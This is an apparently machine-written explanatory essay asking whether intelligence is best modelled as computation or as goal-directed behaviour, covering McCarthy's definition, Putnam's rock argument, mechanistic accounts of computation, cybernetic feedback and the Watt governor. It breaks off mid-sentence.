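# Is intelligence best modelled as goal-directed or as purely computational?

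## What are the rival models of intelligence?

Intelligence is the capacity that people credit to whatever learns, reasons and solves problems well, first humans, then many animals and, more recently, some machines. Researchers have never agreed on a definition and work instead with models, which are simplified accounts of what an intelligent system is and how it operates. Two families of model have shaped the subject. In one, intelligence is a kind of computation, a process that turns inputs into outputs by rule. In the other, intelligence belongs to things that pursue goals and cannot be described without reference to those goals.

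According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the computational model of intelligence goes back to the 17th century, when Thomas Hobbes speculated that thinking consists of simple operations that a suitably organised mechanism could perform. Alan Turing precisely described an idealised computing machine in 1936, and in 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed that networks of neurons in the brain compute. The computational theory of mind, which holds that the mind is a computing system, is now the main paradigm in cognitive science, though it is contested. The rival model treats intelligence as goal-directed. In 1890 the psychologist William James took the pursuit of fixed ends by varying means to be the mark of a mind.

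### The vocabulary

An input is what a system receives, and an output is what it delivers. A vending machine's inputs are coins and a button press, and its output is a can. A mathematical function pairs each input with exactly one output, as a price list pairs each item with a price. An algorithm is a finite set of exact steps that a machine can follow, such as adding two numbers in columns and carrying the tens. Different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, one child may add by counting on her fingers and another by using columns, and someone who sees only their answers cannot tell which child used which method.

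Turing's machine makes the idea of an algorithm precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes a machine with an endless tape divided into cells, a scanner that reads one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A table determines each step from only the current state and the symbol under the scanner. The machine writes a symbol, erases one, or moves one cell left or right, and then enters the state the table specifies.

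A Turing machine can add one to a tally, much as a person does when counting visitors. The tape holds a row of strokes, and the scanner starts at the left end. The machine's table needs two lines. If the scanner reads a stroke, it moves right and continues, and if it reads a blank, it writes a stroke and stops. Seven strokes become eight, so this machine computes the function that adds one. Turing argued that some machine of this sort can replicate any symbolic procedure that a person can carry out by rule, and almost everyone since has agreed.

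The rest of this discussion uses "computation" to mean a process that transforms states by a rule we can describe without mentioning what the states are made of. For example, a tally comes out the same in pencil, chalk or pebbles.

A goal is a state or outcome towards which a system's behaviour is directed. A commuter who takes the bus when the train is cancelled has the goal of getting to work. James compared an air bubble, which rises through water into an upturned jar and stays there, with a frog, which keeps trying until it finds a way round the rim. In the loosest sense, an agent is a system that acts on an environment, as a robot vacuum cleaner acts on a floor. Stricter definitions also require goals, or a body that maintains itself.

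A policy is a function that takes an agent's history of observations and gives its action, or the probability of each possible action. A driver's habits at traffic lights are a small policy: stop on red, go on green, brake early on amber if the road is wet. One can write out a policy in full without naming a goal. The driver's rules are the same whether she follows them to stay alive or to avoid a fine.

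### Four claims

Much of the argument over the two families of model runs together four separate claims:

- The description claim: one can describe intelligence computationally.
- The identity claim: intelligence is nothing but computation.
- The concept claim: nothing counts as intelligent unless it has goals.
- The life claim: nothing has goals unless it has a living body.

The claim that intelligence can be described computationally is weak, since meteorologists describe storms computationally and nobody concludes that storms compute. *Computational Modelling vs. Computational Explanation* (Piccinini, 2007) distinguishes modelling a system computationally from explaining it computationally. A computational explanation requires the system under study to do the computing, not just the scientist's computer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*,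 the computations that a cognitive system performs must causally explain its behaviour.

Defenders of the classical computational theory of mind accept that stronger requirement. They hold that the mind "literally is a computing system" and that the same computational description could be true of neurons, silicon chips, or pulleys and levers. Even this view does not have to imply the identity claim, because a theorist may apply it to reasoning and decision-making and say nothing about sensations, for example.

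The concept claim is about what the word "intelligent" means, not what goes on inside an intelligent thing. Being punctual, for example, requires having an appointment to keep, but we can't learn from this how punctual people manage to arrive on time. So a person can hold that intelligence requires goals and that intelligent things reach them entirely by computation.

The life claim is only about goals, so someone who accepts it but rejects the concept claim can allow that a lifeless machine might be intelligent without having any goals. Someone who accepts both must say that only living things are intelligent. That conclusion conflicts with the identity claim if a lifeless machine could run the computation that constitutes a person's intelligence, since computation does not depend on material. The machine would be intelligent according to the identity claim but unintelligent according to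 the other two claims together. Anyone who wants to keep all three has to deny that a lifeless machine could run that computation.

### McCarthy's definition and Sutton's comment

The best-known attempt to combine computation and goals comes from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". His *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for lay readers, defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world."

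The phrase "computational part" separates intelligence from other things that help a person achieve goals, such as muscle, money and luck. Suppose two people want to cross a river, and one has a better boat while the other works out where the current is slack. Both may get across, but only the second does so through intelligence in McCarthy's sense. The definition commits him to both the description claim (there is a computational part to describe) and the concept claim (it is part of an ability to achieve goals), which are compatible. It does not commit him to the life claim, and he said that some machines have intelligence of some kind and degree. He also admitted that nobody could yet characterise in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent.

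Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward and penalty), has long defended the same combination. In *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence* and notes written over the following week, Sutton (2001) held that the mind is both computational and purposive, and he used James's example of the frog to explain purpose. In 2016, he called McCarthy's definition one of the best available but thought that what it means to have a goal still needed explaining.

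Sutton's answer was that a system has a goal only relative to an observer, when that observer can understand it better by its outcomes than by its mechanisms. A thermostat has a goal for a home-owner, who understands it best as something that keeps the room at a set temperature, but not for a repairman, who needs to know about its parts. Similarly, a weak player does best to treat a chess program as trying to deliver checkmate, while its programmer may predict and beat it by knowing how shallowly it searches. Sutton took the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" is the practice of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals and acting sensibly on them.

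The frog and the thermostat support slightly different views of goals. Persistence round an obstacle looks like a fact about the frog, whoever is watching, whereas the thermostat's goal depends on the observer. One can reconcile them by saying that persistence makes the outcome the better guide, since the frog's route is hard to predict but its destination is not. But that is a substantive theory of goals, which McCarthy's one sentence does not contain.

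### Four positions

Current views fall roughly into four positions. Unlike the first three, the fourth is a view about goals, and it can be added to some of the others.

| Position | Is intelligence computation? | Does it require goals? | What are goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation without goals | Yes | No | Left open |
| Computation in the service of goals | Yes | Yes | Outcomes or rewards that set the problem |
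| Goal-directed life | No | Yes | The organism's own ends, rooted in staying alive |
| Goals as description | Left open | Left open | A useful way for an observer to describe a system |

The roboticist Oliver Brock offers a computational model that does not define intelligence by goals, though he does not deny that intelligent things have them. *Intelligence as Computation* (Brock, 2024) treats intelligence as a subset of all possible computations, distinguished by computational principles that researchers have yet to determine. Brock looks for these principles in the mechanism rather than the behaviour because, he argues, behaviour varies without limit as the environment changes, while the agent's physical make-up limits the mechanism. In his view, the mechanics of a body also compute, so a model can emphasise the body without rejecting computation.

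Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a more pointed denial in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. A reader quotes passages from it beneath *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the piece by the philosophy news site Daily Nous. In these passages, they grant that language models do not form independent goals but answer that "intelligence does not require autonomy". Their example is the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked. This rejects the requirement that a system set its own goals, though someone could still reply that answering accurately is itself the oracle's goal.

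McCarthy treats intelligence as computation in the service of goals, and so do several builders of learning systems. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, 2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, a number that the agent receives at each step. In an interview about the paper, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton said that "you have to have a goal" and that reward is the modern way to formulate one. He added that reward specifies the problem but not how to solve it, and that the agent may need a good deal of machinery to do well, including a world model (an internal representation that can predict what would follow from an action). Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, built a formal measure of intelligence on a similar definition.

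The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites *The Embodied Mind*, by the biologist Francisco Varela with Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, for the objection that the computational theory is misguided because minds are dynamic, embodied and grounded in metabolism. Theorists in this tradition connect an organism's purposes with autopoiesis, the process by which a living system continuously produces its own parts and boundary. On this view, a bacterium swimming towards sugar has something at stake, unlike a thermostat. These theorists typically accept something close to the life claim, but rejecting computation is a further step, since a biologist could think that only organisms have goals and that they pursue those goals by computing.

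Dennett's intentional stance and Sutton's 2016 comment both treat goals as a way of describing a system. This view is easy to combine with another. Sutton, for example, holds both that intelligence serves goals and that goals are relative to an observer.

### What a model is for

People use models of intelligence to explain, to predict and to build, and one model need not be best at all three. Even with a thermostat, the home-owner wants to predict what it will do, while the repairman wants to fix it. An engineer building a chess machine need not copy a human player, and McCarthy insisted that AI need not confine itself to methods that biologists can observe. He described two lines of research. In one, people study humans and imitate their psychology or physiology; in the other, they study the problems involved in achieving goals in the world. Success in the second would produce a working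 machine but might explain very little about people. Similarly, a goal-based model can predict an animal's next move very accurately without helping a neuroscientist understand how the animal produces it.

Some disagreements between the positions therefore narrow once each side explains what its model is for. Disagreements over the identity claim and the life claim do not, because those claims are about what intelligence or goals are, regardless of which descriptions people find useful.

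### Is there one thing to model?

All this assumes that "intelligence" refers to a single thing. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, argue that AI researchers disagree about this, mostly without saying so. Those they call intelligence realists hold that a single universal computational process constitutes intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that researchers can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that there are many such processes with no common measure, that each makes sense only in the setting where it evolved or operates, and that ranking unlike systems is impossible or meaningless.

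The pluralists' main example is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping a running record of the distances and directions it has travelled. This method would work badly in a forest full of obstacles and landmarks. Realists reply that ants and humans both approximate a solution to the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, and differ only in how they implement it. Pluralists deny that the ant has this problem at all. They say an analyst has looked at different behaviours from outside and read a human-like goal into the ant.

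That rejoinder is close to Sutton's point about thermostats, but the pluralists draw a different conclusion from it. Sutton thinks goals are relative to an observer, and he still compares systems by how well they achieve them. Pluralists distrust the comparison because the observer has a part in choosing the goal.

Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if pluralists count any strategy that suits its setting as intelligent, nearly every surviving species qualifies and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists would do better to ask about other properties, such as how efficient a system is in its environment or how dangerous it is to other agents.

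Few researchers need to accept either view in full. A researcher can believe in a universal process and still test systems one domain at a time, because no universal test is feasible yet. McCarthy is hard to classify because he gave one definition of intelligence for people, animals and machines, but denied that it is a single thing. He said it involves many mechanisms, and a machine may have some and lack others. This dispute is also separate from the one between computation and goals. Both camps, as Oldenburg and colleagues define them, refer to computational processes, but they disagree about how many kinds there are and whether anyone can measure them on one scale.

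## When does a physical system count as computing?

The claim that intelligence is computation means very little until we know which physical systems compute. It places intelligence in a small and interesting class if only calculators, laptops and perhaps brains compute, but it is empty if rocks and walls also compute, and compute anything we like. The mathematical theory of computation does not settle which systems compute, because it is about abstract machines. *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (Maley, 2023) compares it to number theory, which cannot explain how to count clouds.

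### The simple mapping account

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an early and influential answer in the 1960s, now known as the simple mapping account. For a physical system to perform a computation, the account requires only that we can pair the system's physical states with the computation's states so that the two change in step. If f is the pairing, then whenever the computation goes from state s1 to state s2, and the system is in a physical state p1 with f(p1) = s1, the system must go next into some physical state p2 with f(p2) = s2.

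It is too easy to pair a system's physical states with computational states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a rock warming in the morning sun. Suppose the rock gains one degree every ten minutes, and a machine has two states, 0 and 1, and switches between them at every step. We can make the rock "implement" this machine just by labelling its successive temperatures alternately 0 and 1.

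| Time | Temperature of the rock | Labels for a machine that alternates 0 and 1 | Labels for a machine that cycles through A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 10°C | 0 | A |
| 8:10 | 11°C | 1 | B |
| 8:20 | 12°C | 0 | C |
| 8:30 | 13°C | 1 | A |

During this half-hour, a state labelled 0 always leads to a state labelled 1, and vice versa, so the rock meets the definition. With the labels in the last column, the same rock counts as a different machine on the same morning.

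In 1988 Putnam turned this trick into a proof, which Chalmers reconstructs in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a table of which state follows which. An inputless one runs without outside signals, like traffic lights on a timer. Putnam assumed that an ordinary open system, exposed to light and gravity from its surroundings, is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. We can divide the behaviour of any such system from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals. The set s1 contains the total states the system passes through in the first minute, s2 contains those in the second, and so on up to s7. These sets don't overlap, because no total state recurs.

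If a system passes in order through seven sets of physical states, s1 to s7, we can define a new state, a, as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and another, b, as being in s2, s4 or s6. The system then goes through the sequence abababa, which matches an automaton that alternates between two states. A different grouping of the seven sets will match a different automaton. Putnam concluded that every ordinary open system implements every inputless finite automaton.

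Putnam's result is weaker for automata with inputs and outputs, since a rock does not respond to keystrokes. For these, he claimed only that a system with the right input and output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. If one machine outputs zero for every number it receives, and another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way, the first machine implements the second by Putnam's argument. Even this weaker claim would therefore make a theory that defines minds by their inner organisation no different from one that defines them by behaviour alone.

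Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, made a similar claim about the wall behind him. He said it was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would run any program, including any that a brain runs. Searle allowed that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude walls, but he thought a deeper problem would remain. In his view, a voltage is a 1 only because someone treats it as a 1, so ones and zeros are not physical features like mass. Similarly, he said, we might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but they function as chairs only when someone uses or regards them as chairs.

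### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers replied that Putnam's labels only record what happened on one occasion. A real implementation must also satisfy conditionals: if the system were in state p, however it got there, it would go into state q. The rock fails this test. At 11°C in the evening it will cool, not warm, and even in the morning it warms because of the sun, not because it is at 11°C. Putnam's construction also leaves out every transition that the machine did not happen to make. A vending machine's table, for example, specifies what happens when a customer puts in too little money, even on a day when no one does.

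Chalmers then found a counterexample to his own repair. Suppose one part of the rock reliably runs through a series of states (a clock) and another part stays wherever it is set (a dial). With suitable labels, the rock satisfies the conditionals for every inputless automaton. He concluded that these automata have too little structure to describe a mind, since each state has only one possible successor. Automata with inputs are better, but a system with a dial and a record of all its past inputs still implements every automaton that shares its input and output behaviour.

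He solved this by using automata whose states have several parts, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the machine's table specifies. Relabelling could fake this only if every region contained a record of all the others. With three regions, the system would have to triple in size at each step, which no rock can do. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size.

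Chalmers admitted that his account is imperfect. The impossibly large fakes still satisfy it, and the rule about separate regions seems too strict for ordinary computers, which move data around in memory. He also holds that every physical system implements some trivial automaton, so rocks do compute, though not much. People who accept this can reply that the particular computation a system performs explains its behaviour. That is reasonable, but it means that computing alone does not distinguish minds from rocks.

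Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objected to the appeal to unrealised possibilities. He argued that, over a finite time, every open system implements the series of states, or trace, that an automaton goes through on a particular run of a program. Philosophers disagree about whether a trace is enough for conscious experience, but it is surely not enough for intelligence. A film of a chess game, for example, shows every move in the right order but can't respond to a different opening.

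Chalmers's account also answers much of what Searle said about the wall. We can choose which of a system's many computational descriptions to use, but our choice does not make the description true, and the wall almost certainly lacks the causal organisation that WordStar requires. Searle's comparison with chairs is harder to answer. He agreed that we might discover events in a brain with the same pattern as a running program, but denied that the pattern would be a computation unless someone interpreted it as one. The remaining dispute is whether computing, like being a chair, involves a user.

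### Representations

Many philosophers of mind favour another restriction, that computing is the processing of representations, which are states that stand for something. The rock's temperatures stand for nothing, so the rock does not compute. Shagrir defends a version of this semantic account in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, and Maley supports it with the example of differential gears. These gears let a car's wheels on opposite sides turn at different speeds, and the same kind of gear did arithmetic in old mechanical computers. Maley argues that the two uses differ because the gear's rotation represented a number in the computer.

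Piccinini objected in a blog post, *Does Computation Require Representation?*, that a computer can put meaningless strings of letters in alphabetical order. Shagrir and Maley accept that, on their view, a machine can physically implement an abstract automaton without computing anything. For example, a machine that adds a stroke to a tally computes if the strokes stand for visitors, but not if they stand for nothing. This is hard to reconcile with computer science, where the standard definitions do not mention meaning. The semantic account also needs a theory of representation, and nobody has a complete one. If any state that carries information counts as a representation, the rock's temperature is one after all, since it carries information about the sun.

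### Functions

In *Computing Mechanisms*, Piccinini (2007) proposed to define computing without appealing to representation. He takes a mechanism to be a system whose abilities come from the functions of its parts and how they are organised. A function here is a job. The heart's function, for example, is to pump blood, not to make the noise it also makes. On this mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to produce outputs from inputs, and possibly internal states, according to a general rule.

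One argument for appealing to a system's function is that computers make mistakes. Suppose a faulty calculator displays 13 for 7 + 5. On a purely causal account, it has correctly computed some other mathematical function, one that gives 13 for those inputs. On the mechanistic account, the calculator's function is to add, and it failed to do so. Engineers work hard to prevent such failures, and Piccinini thinks a good account of computing should make sense of that work.

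Requiring a computing system to have a function also excludes many things that do not seem to compute, such as hurricanes and planetary systems, which have no functions. Stomachs have functions, but digestion depends on particular chemicals, and Piccinini's later formulation requires computation to be medium-independent. A medium-independent process responds only to certain differences in what it handles, such as high and low voltage, so a different material with the same differences could be used instead.

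Maley argues that requiring computation to be medium-independent lets in too much or too little. In an ordinary door lock, the input is the series of heights along the key, the internal state is the setting of the pins, and the output is locked or unlocked. The lock responds to the heights and not to the key's colour, temperature or metal, and handling keys this way is its function, so it counts as computing. Similar reasoning applies to lawn sprinklers, torque wrenches and the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. The alternative is to count a process as medium-independent only if its rule is defined without reference to anything physical. Digital computers meet this test because their designers start from such a rule, but neurons come with no such definition, so no brain could qualify.

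A defender of Piccinini's definition might accept that a lock computes in a small way, since it compares one series of heights with another, but would find it harder to accept that the sprinkler does. The defender can't exclude locks on the grounds that they must physically hold a door shut, because brains must physically move muscles. Maley's objection does not refute the idea of a computing function, but it shows that medium independence, as Piccinini defines it, does not distinguish brains and laptops from many ordinary devices, such as locks and sprinklers.

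### The robust mapping account

Anderson and Piccinini present a different approach, the robust mapping account, in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*. They developed the account in a 2024 book. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the account returns to pairing physical states with computational states but sets three conditions. The system must have physical states for every value of every variable in the computation, and the physical changes must match the computational ones. The third and most important condition is that each physical state must be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the computational state it is paired with.

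The rock fails the third condition. Someone who knows only that the two-state machine is in state 0 can't tell whether this is the first 0 or the second, but someone who knows that the rock is at 12°C can tell that it is the second. The temperature contains information that the label doesn't, so the labels have been assigned to a process with a different structure. In a well-made circuit, by contrast, any voltage from 4.5 to 5.5 volts might count as a 1, and knowing the exact voltage doesn't help us predict what the computation will do next any better than knowing that it is a 1.

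This excludes the rock without relying on meanings, functions or a special kind of cause. But without functions, there is no obvious basis for saying that the faulty calculator should have displayed 12.

### Do goals come before computation?

If the mechanistic account is right, purpose is part of the definition of computing. Anyone who calls intelligence computation would then already be including goals, which would seem to undermine the contrast between computational and goal-directed models of intelligence. Whether this follows depends on what a function is.

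In 2007 Piccinini did not choose between theories of function, but in a later blog post he says that the relevant functions are causal contributions to the goals of organisms. On this view, nothing can compute unless organisms exist. Unlike Searle, though, Piccinini does not think anyone has to interpret the process. He points out that if a mind could compute only when another mind interpreted it, the second mind would need a third, and so on without end.

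This account defines computation in terms of goals, but they need not be the goals of the thing that computes. A pocket calculator has no goals, and it computes because it serves those of the people who make and use it. The goals in question are also very basic, mainly survival and reproduction, and Piccinini holds that ordinary causal facts determine whether something serves them. A theorist can therefore explain a person's desires as products of computation in the brain without arguing in a circle, because what counts as computing depends on the organism's survival, which is not a desire that the brain computes.

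Suppose a laptop formed by chance on a planet where nothing had ever lived, and it ran just as an ordinary laptop does. If, as this account holds, computing requires contributing to some organism's goals, the laptop does not compute. If intelligence is also nothing but computation, a machine formed by chance on that planet could solve every problem it met and still not be intelligent. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to reject either the claim that intelligence is just computation or the claim that computing depends on functions.

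Another difficulty for mechanists is that we seem to need to know what a mechanism does before we can tell what it contributes to an organism, and by then there may be nothing left for its function to explain. Mechanists can answer that investigators start with a rough idea and refine it, as they did with the heart, though it is harder to guess from outside that an organ computes than that it pumps. Coelho Mollo (2018) examines a further tension in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?* Computation is supposed to be the same in any medium, but whether something serves a purpose depends on its particular physical properties. He argues that mechanists can resolve this by looking more closely at what gives a system its function.

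Those who define computation without functions deny that computation depends on goals. For Chalmers, a system's causal organisation determines what it computes, so the laptop on the dead planet computes like any other. The robust mapping account has the same result. Some mechanists still emphasise parts and organisation but say that which activity counts as the function depends on the investigator's question. On their view, most systems compute something from somebody's point of view, but a system's physical behaviour still limits how it can be described. If a chip responds to 2.5 volts exactly as it responds to zero, nobody can truthfully describe it as grouping 2.5 volts with 5.

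Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account*, keeps the simple mapping account and accepts its implication that even rocks compute. He notes that a person working through a Turing machine's steps on paper is a model case of computing, although no line on the page causes the next. He holds that there is no deep fact about whether a system computes, only descriptions that are more or less useful to us, and he likens this to Dennett's intentional stance. It is very useful to describe a desktop computer as computing and nearly useless to describe a stone that way. On this account, the purpose involved in computing belongs to the person describing the system.

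Under all of these accounts, a system can compute without having goals of its own. Anyone who thinks that intelligence requires having goals therefore needs an argument that does not rest on the definition of computation.

### Simulating and computing

The claim that a computer could simulate minds is weaker than the claim that minds compute, and the same is true of storms. Searle thought it obvious that a computer can simulate the brain, because it can carry out any process that we can describe as a precise series of steps. But a word processor can simulate a typewriter, and this doesn't mean that typewriters ran word-processing programs. Some biologists and philosophers dispute even that computers can simulate living things.

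The view that a physical system performs every computation that models it has strange results. Astronomers can model a galaxy as a grid of cells, and they can choose the size of the cells, the length of each time step and the rules. Each set of choices gives a different computation, and the galaxy would be performing all of them at once.

Simulating a process sometimes amounts to carrying it out. A program that simulates a calculator really adds, but a program that simulates a storm produces no rain. Defenders of the computational view think intelligence is like adding, because the brain processes information and a computer can process the same information. Searle replied that brains do not process information in the sense that computers do. A successful simulation of the brain would not settle the disagreement, because a process can be simulated whether or not it is itself a computation.

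Better evidence would come from the brain's own workings. The philosopher Jack Copeland complained that Putnam's labels are assigned after the fact, which suggests testing whether labels assigned in advance predict what happens next. The rock would fail this test, because labelling 10°C as 0 and 11°C as 1 gives us no basis for labelling 14°C. In a brain, researchers could pick out some states of its neurons, such as rates of firing, and use a proposed computation to predict how other neurons would respond, including to stimulation that the brain would not normally receive. Correct predictions would be good evidence of computing in Chalmers's sense. The mechanistic account would require only one more thing, that the process help the animal, which is seldom in doubt.

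Such evidence could show that brains compute and that their computations explain what brains do, but not that intelligence is nothing but computation. Piccinini says that performing computations is nowhere near sufficient for having a mind, and that if any computations were sufficient, they would have to be very special. Anyone who identifies intelligence with computation has to say which computations those are.

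## Is intelligent behaviour a matter of input, process and output?

A pocket calculator takes in numbers, processes them, displays a result and then stops. Many accounts of the mind have the same structure, in which the senses deliver data, thinking settles what to do, and the muscles do it. If intelligence works like this, we might be able to find the computations that matter by asking which outputs an intelligent system gives for which inputs. The usual objection is that behaviour is a loop. An animal's actions change what it senses next, which changes its next action, so the input is never complete.

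### Purpose as feedback

The best-known early statement of this idea came out of wartime engineering. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. They later wrote about purpose in general with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a goal. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the behaving thing reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful, but a clock, though designed for a purpose, is not, because its hands are not moving towards any final condition.

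"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Feedback uses an action's effects to correct the next action, and it is negative when the correction reduces the error, the difference between the present state and the goal. A frog's strike at a fly is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over before a signal from the eye could alter it. The paper also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which is hard to reconcile with the frog example unless seeing the fly before the strike counts as feedback.

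Teleology had a bad name in science because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. Feedback removes this difficulty because the present error causes the behaviour. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defined behaviour in terms of inputs and outputs, and added a route from the output back to the input.

### A heater with and without feedback

Suppose a heater set to 20 degrees starts in a room at 12 degrees and closes half the remaining gap at each step, so the room warms to 16, 18 and then 19 degrees. An engineer who knew the room could have worked out the same heating beforehand and written it as a schedule: add 4 degrees, then 2, then 1, then 0.5 and so on. After the third step, a draught from an open door cools the room by 4 degrees.

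| Step | Heat added by feedback | Room with feedback | Heat added by schedule | Room with schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 12 | – | 12 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 19 | 1 | 19 |
| Draught | – | 15 | – | 15 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 0.5 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 18.75 | 0.25 | 15.75 |
| 6 | 0.625 | 19.375 | 0.125 | 15.875 |

The two methods behave identically until the door opens. After that, the schedule cannot bring the room above 16 degrees, because it had only 1 degree of heating left. Neither method explicitly accounts for draughts, but the feedback rule uses the next temperature reading, which includes the effect of this one.

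Feedback can also leave a lasting error or overreact. If the draught kept removing 1 degree at every step, the room would settle at 18 degrees, where correcting half of the remaining 2-degree gap only replaces the lost heat. Engineers fix this by making the device also respond to its accumulated past errors, which requires memory. Overreaction is worse because each correction can increase the error. A device that could both heat and cool, and that corrected by two and a half times the gap, would take the room from 12 degrees to 32, then to 2, then to 47.

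Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When such a patient carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in movement. They based this guess on an analogy, but they would not have made it if they had pictured the brain as a one-way line from input to output.

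### Does this make purpose too cheap?

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the 1943 paper's definitions were too broad. The paper defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that a still object then "behaves" whenever things move around it. He also noted that two things are correlated, in the ordinary sense, if they stand in almost any relation to each other, so final conditions are easy to find. For example, a stone that rolls down a hill ends up in a definite spatial relation to the ditch at the bottom.

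Perry (1917) had already made a similar point in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*. When a body slows down and stops, he argued, its final rest is no more the purpose of its earlier motion than any other later moment is. In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" can exclude the stone because it requires purposeful behaviour to be active, with the object itself supplying the energy, and teleological behaviour to correct errors as well. A stone does neither. Even a marble that returns to the bottom of a bowl after a push is passive, because its energy comes from the push. A heater meets both conditions, but Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without bringing in human purposes. Without them, it is unclear why the heater's goal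 should be 20 degrees rather than burning gas.

Part of the answer is that the heater's correction changes direction or stops at 20 degrees, regardless of what anyone wants. This fact about the heater does not show that the goal is the heater's own. Taylor went on to explain purpose in terms of desire and belief, which heaters lack.

The example also shows a mistake in the 1943 definition. In the steady draught, the final condition is 18 degrees, but the heater is still correcting towards 20. Similarly, a woman who searches her house all evening for a passport she left on a train is behaving purposefully, even though she receives no signals from the passport and her search will not end in any relation to it. A feedback theorist has to locate the standard inside the searcher, as something she compares with what she finds.

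### Controlling what one perceives

William Powers (1978) based his theory of behaviour on the idea that a natural control system is organised around the effects of its actions on its own inputs. The system compares its perception with an internal reference value and acts to reduce the difference. Powers concluded that organisms control what they perceive rather than what they do.

A driver on a windy road wants to stay in the middle of the lane. She moves the wheel differently with every gust and could not list the movements afterwards, but her view of the lane stays nearly constant. Let d be how far the wind alone would push the car off course, o the effect of her steering and p the error she sees, so that p = o + d. If she steers against the error with strength k, then o = −kp, so p = d/(1 + k). With k = 99, a gust that would have pushed the car a metre off course leaves it only a centimetre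 out, because her steering cancels the other 99 centimetres.

This is a problem for anyone who studies behaviour by recording stimuli and responses. If the driver's k were 199, her steering would make up 99.5 centimetres instead of 99. An experimenter who compared gusts with steering would find a very regular relation, nearly the same for both drivers, and would learn much more about the wind than about the person. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin makes a general objection to neuroscience. He argues that its standard analysis, in which earlier inputs cause later outputs, does not apply to any control system with negative feedback, and that organisms are collections of such systems.

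Powers's claim that organisms control what they perceive, "not what they do", is either overstated or nearly empty. A dancer seems to control exactly what she does. Powers's followers can reply that she controls the felt position of her limbs, which is a perception, but if every controlled movement counts as a controlled perception, the contrast disappears. The theory also needs an explanation of where reference values come from. One loop can set the reference for another, as the wish to be home by six sets a driving speed, but the series has to start somewhere, perhaps in the need of living things to maintain themselves.

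The philosopher Susan Hurley called the linear picture the "classical sandwich", with perception and action as the slices of bread and cognition as the filling. She objected to the order of the layers and to the idea that they are separate. She proposed that the mind may instead consist of many loops, each running from sensing through action and the world back to sensing, and that thought arises from the way they combine. Some evidence comes from people whose eye muscles are paralysed. When they try to look to one side, the scene appears to jump although the image on the retina has not moved, so what they see depends partly on what they are trying to do.

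That is good evidence against perception as a self-contained first stage. A computational theorist can accept it and add a connection to the model, from the command that moves the eye to the process that interprets the image. Hurley's objection counts against one arrangement of the processing but does not settle whether processing is involved at all.

### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder took up that further question in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). His main example was the governor, a device that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the 18th century. Maley listed the same device among those that Piccinini's definition of computing includes.

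A steam engine turns a heavy flywheel, and the machinery it drives needs a steady speed. The speed rises when the boiler pressure rises and drops when the machines have more work to do. Watt connected the flywheel to an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. As the spindle turns faster, the arms swing outwards and upwards. A linkage joins the arms to the throttle valve, so when the arms rise, less steam flows and the engine slows. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

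Let θ be the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω the speed of the engine. Van Gelder gave this equation for the arms:

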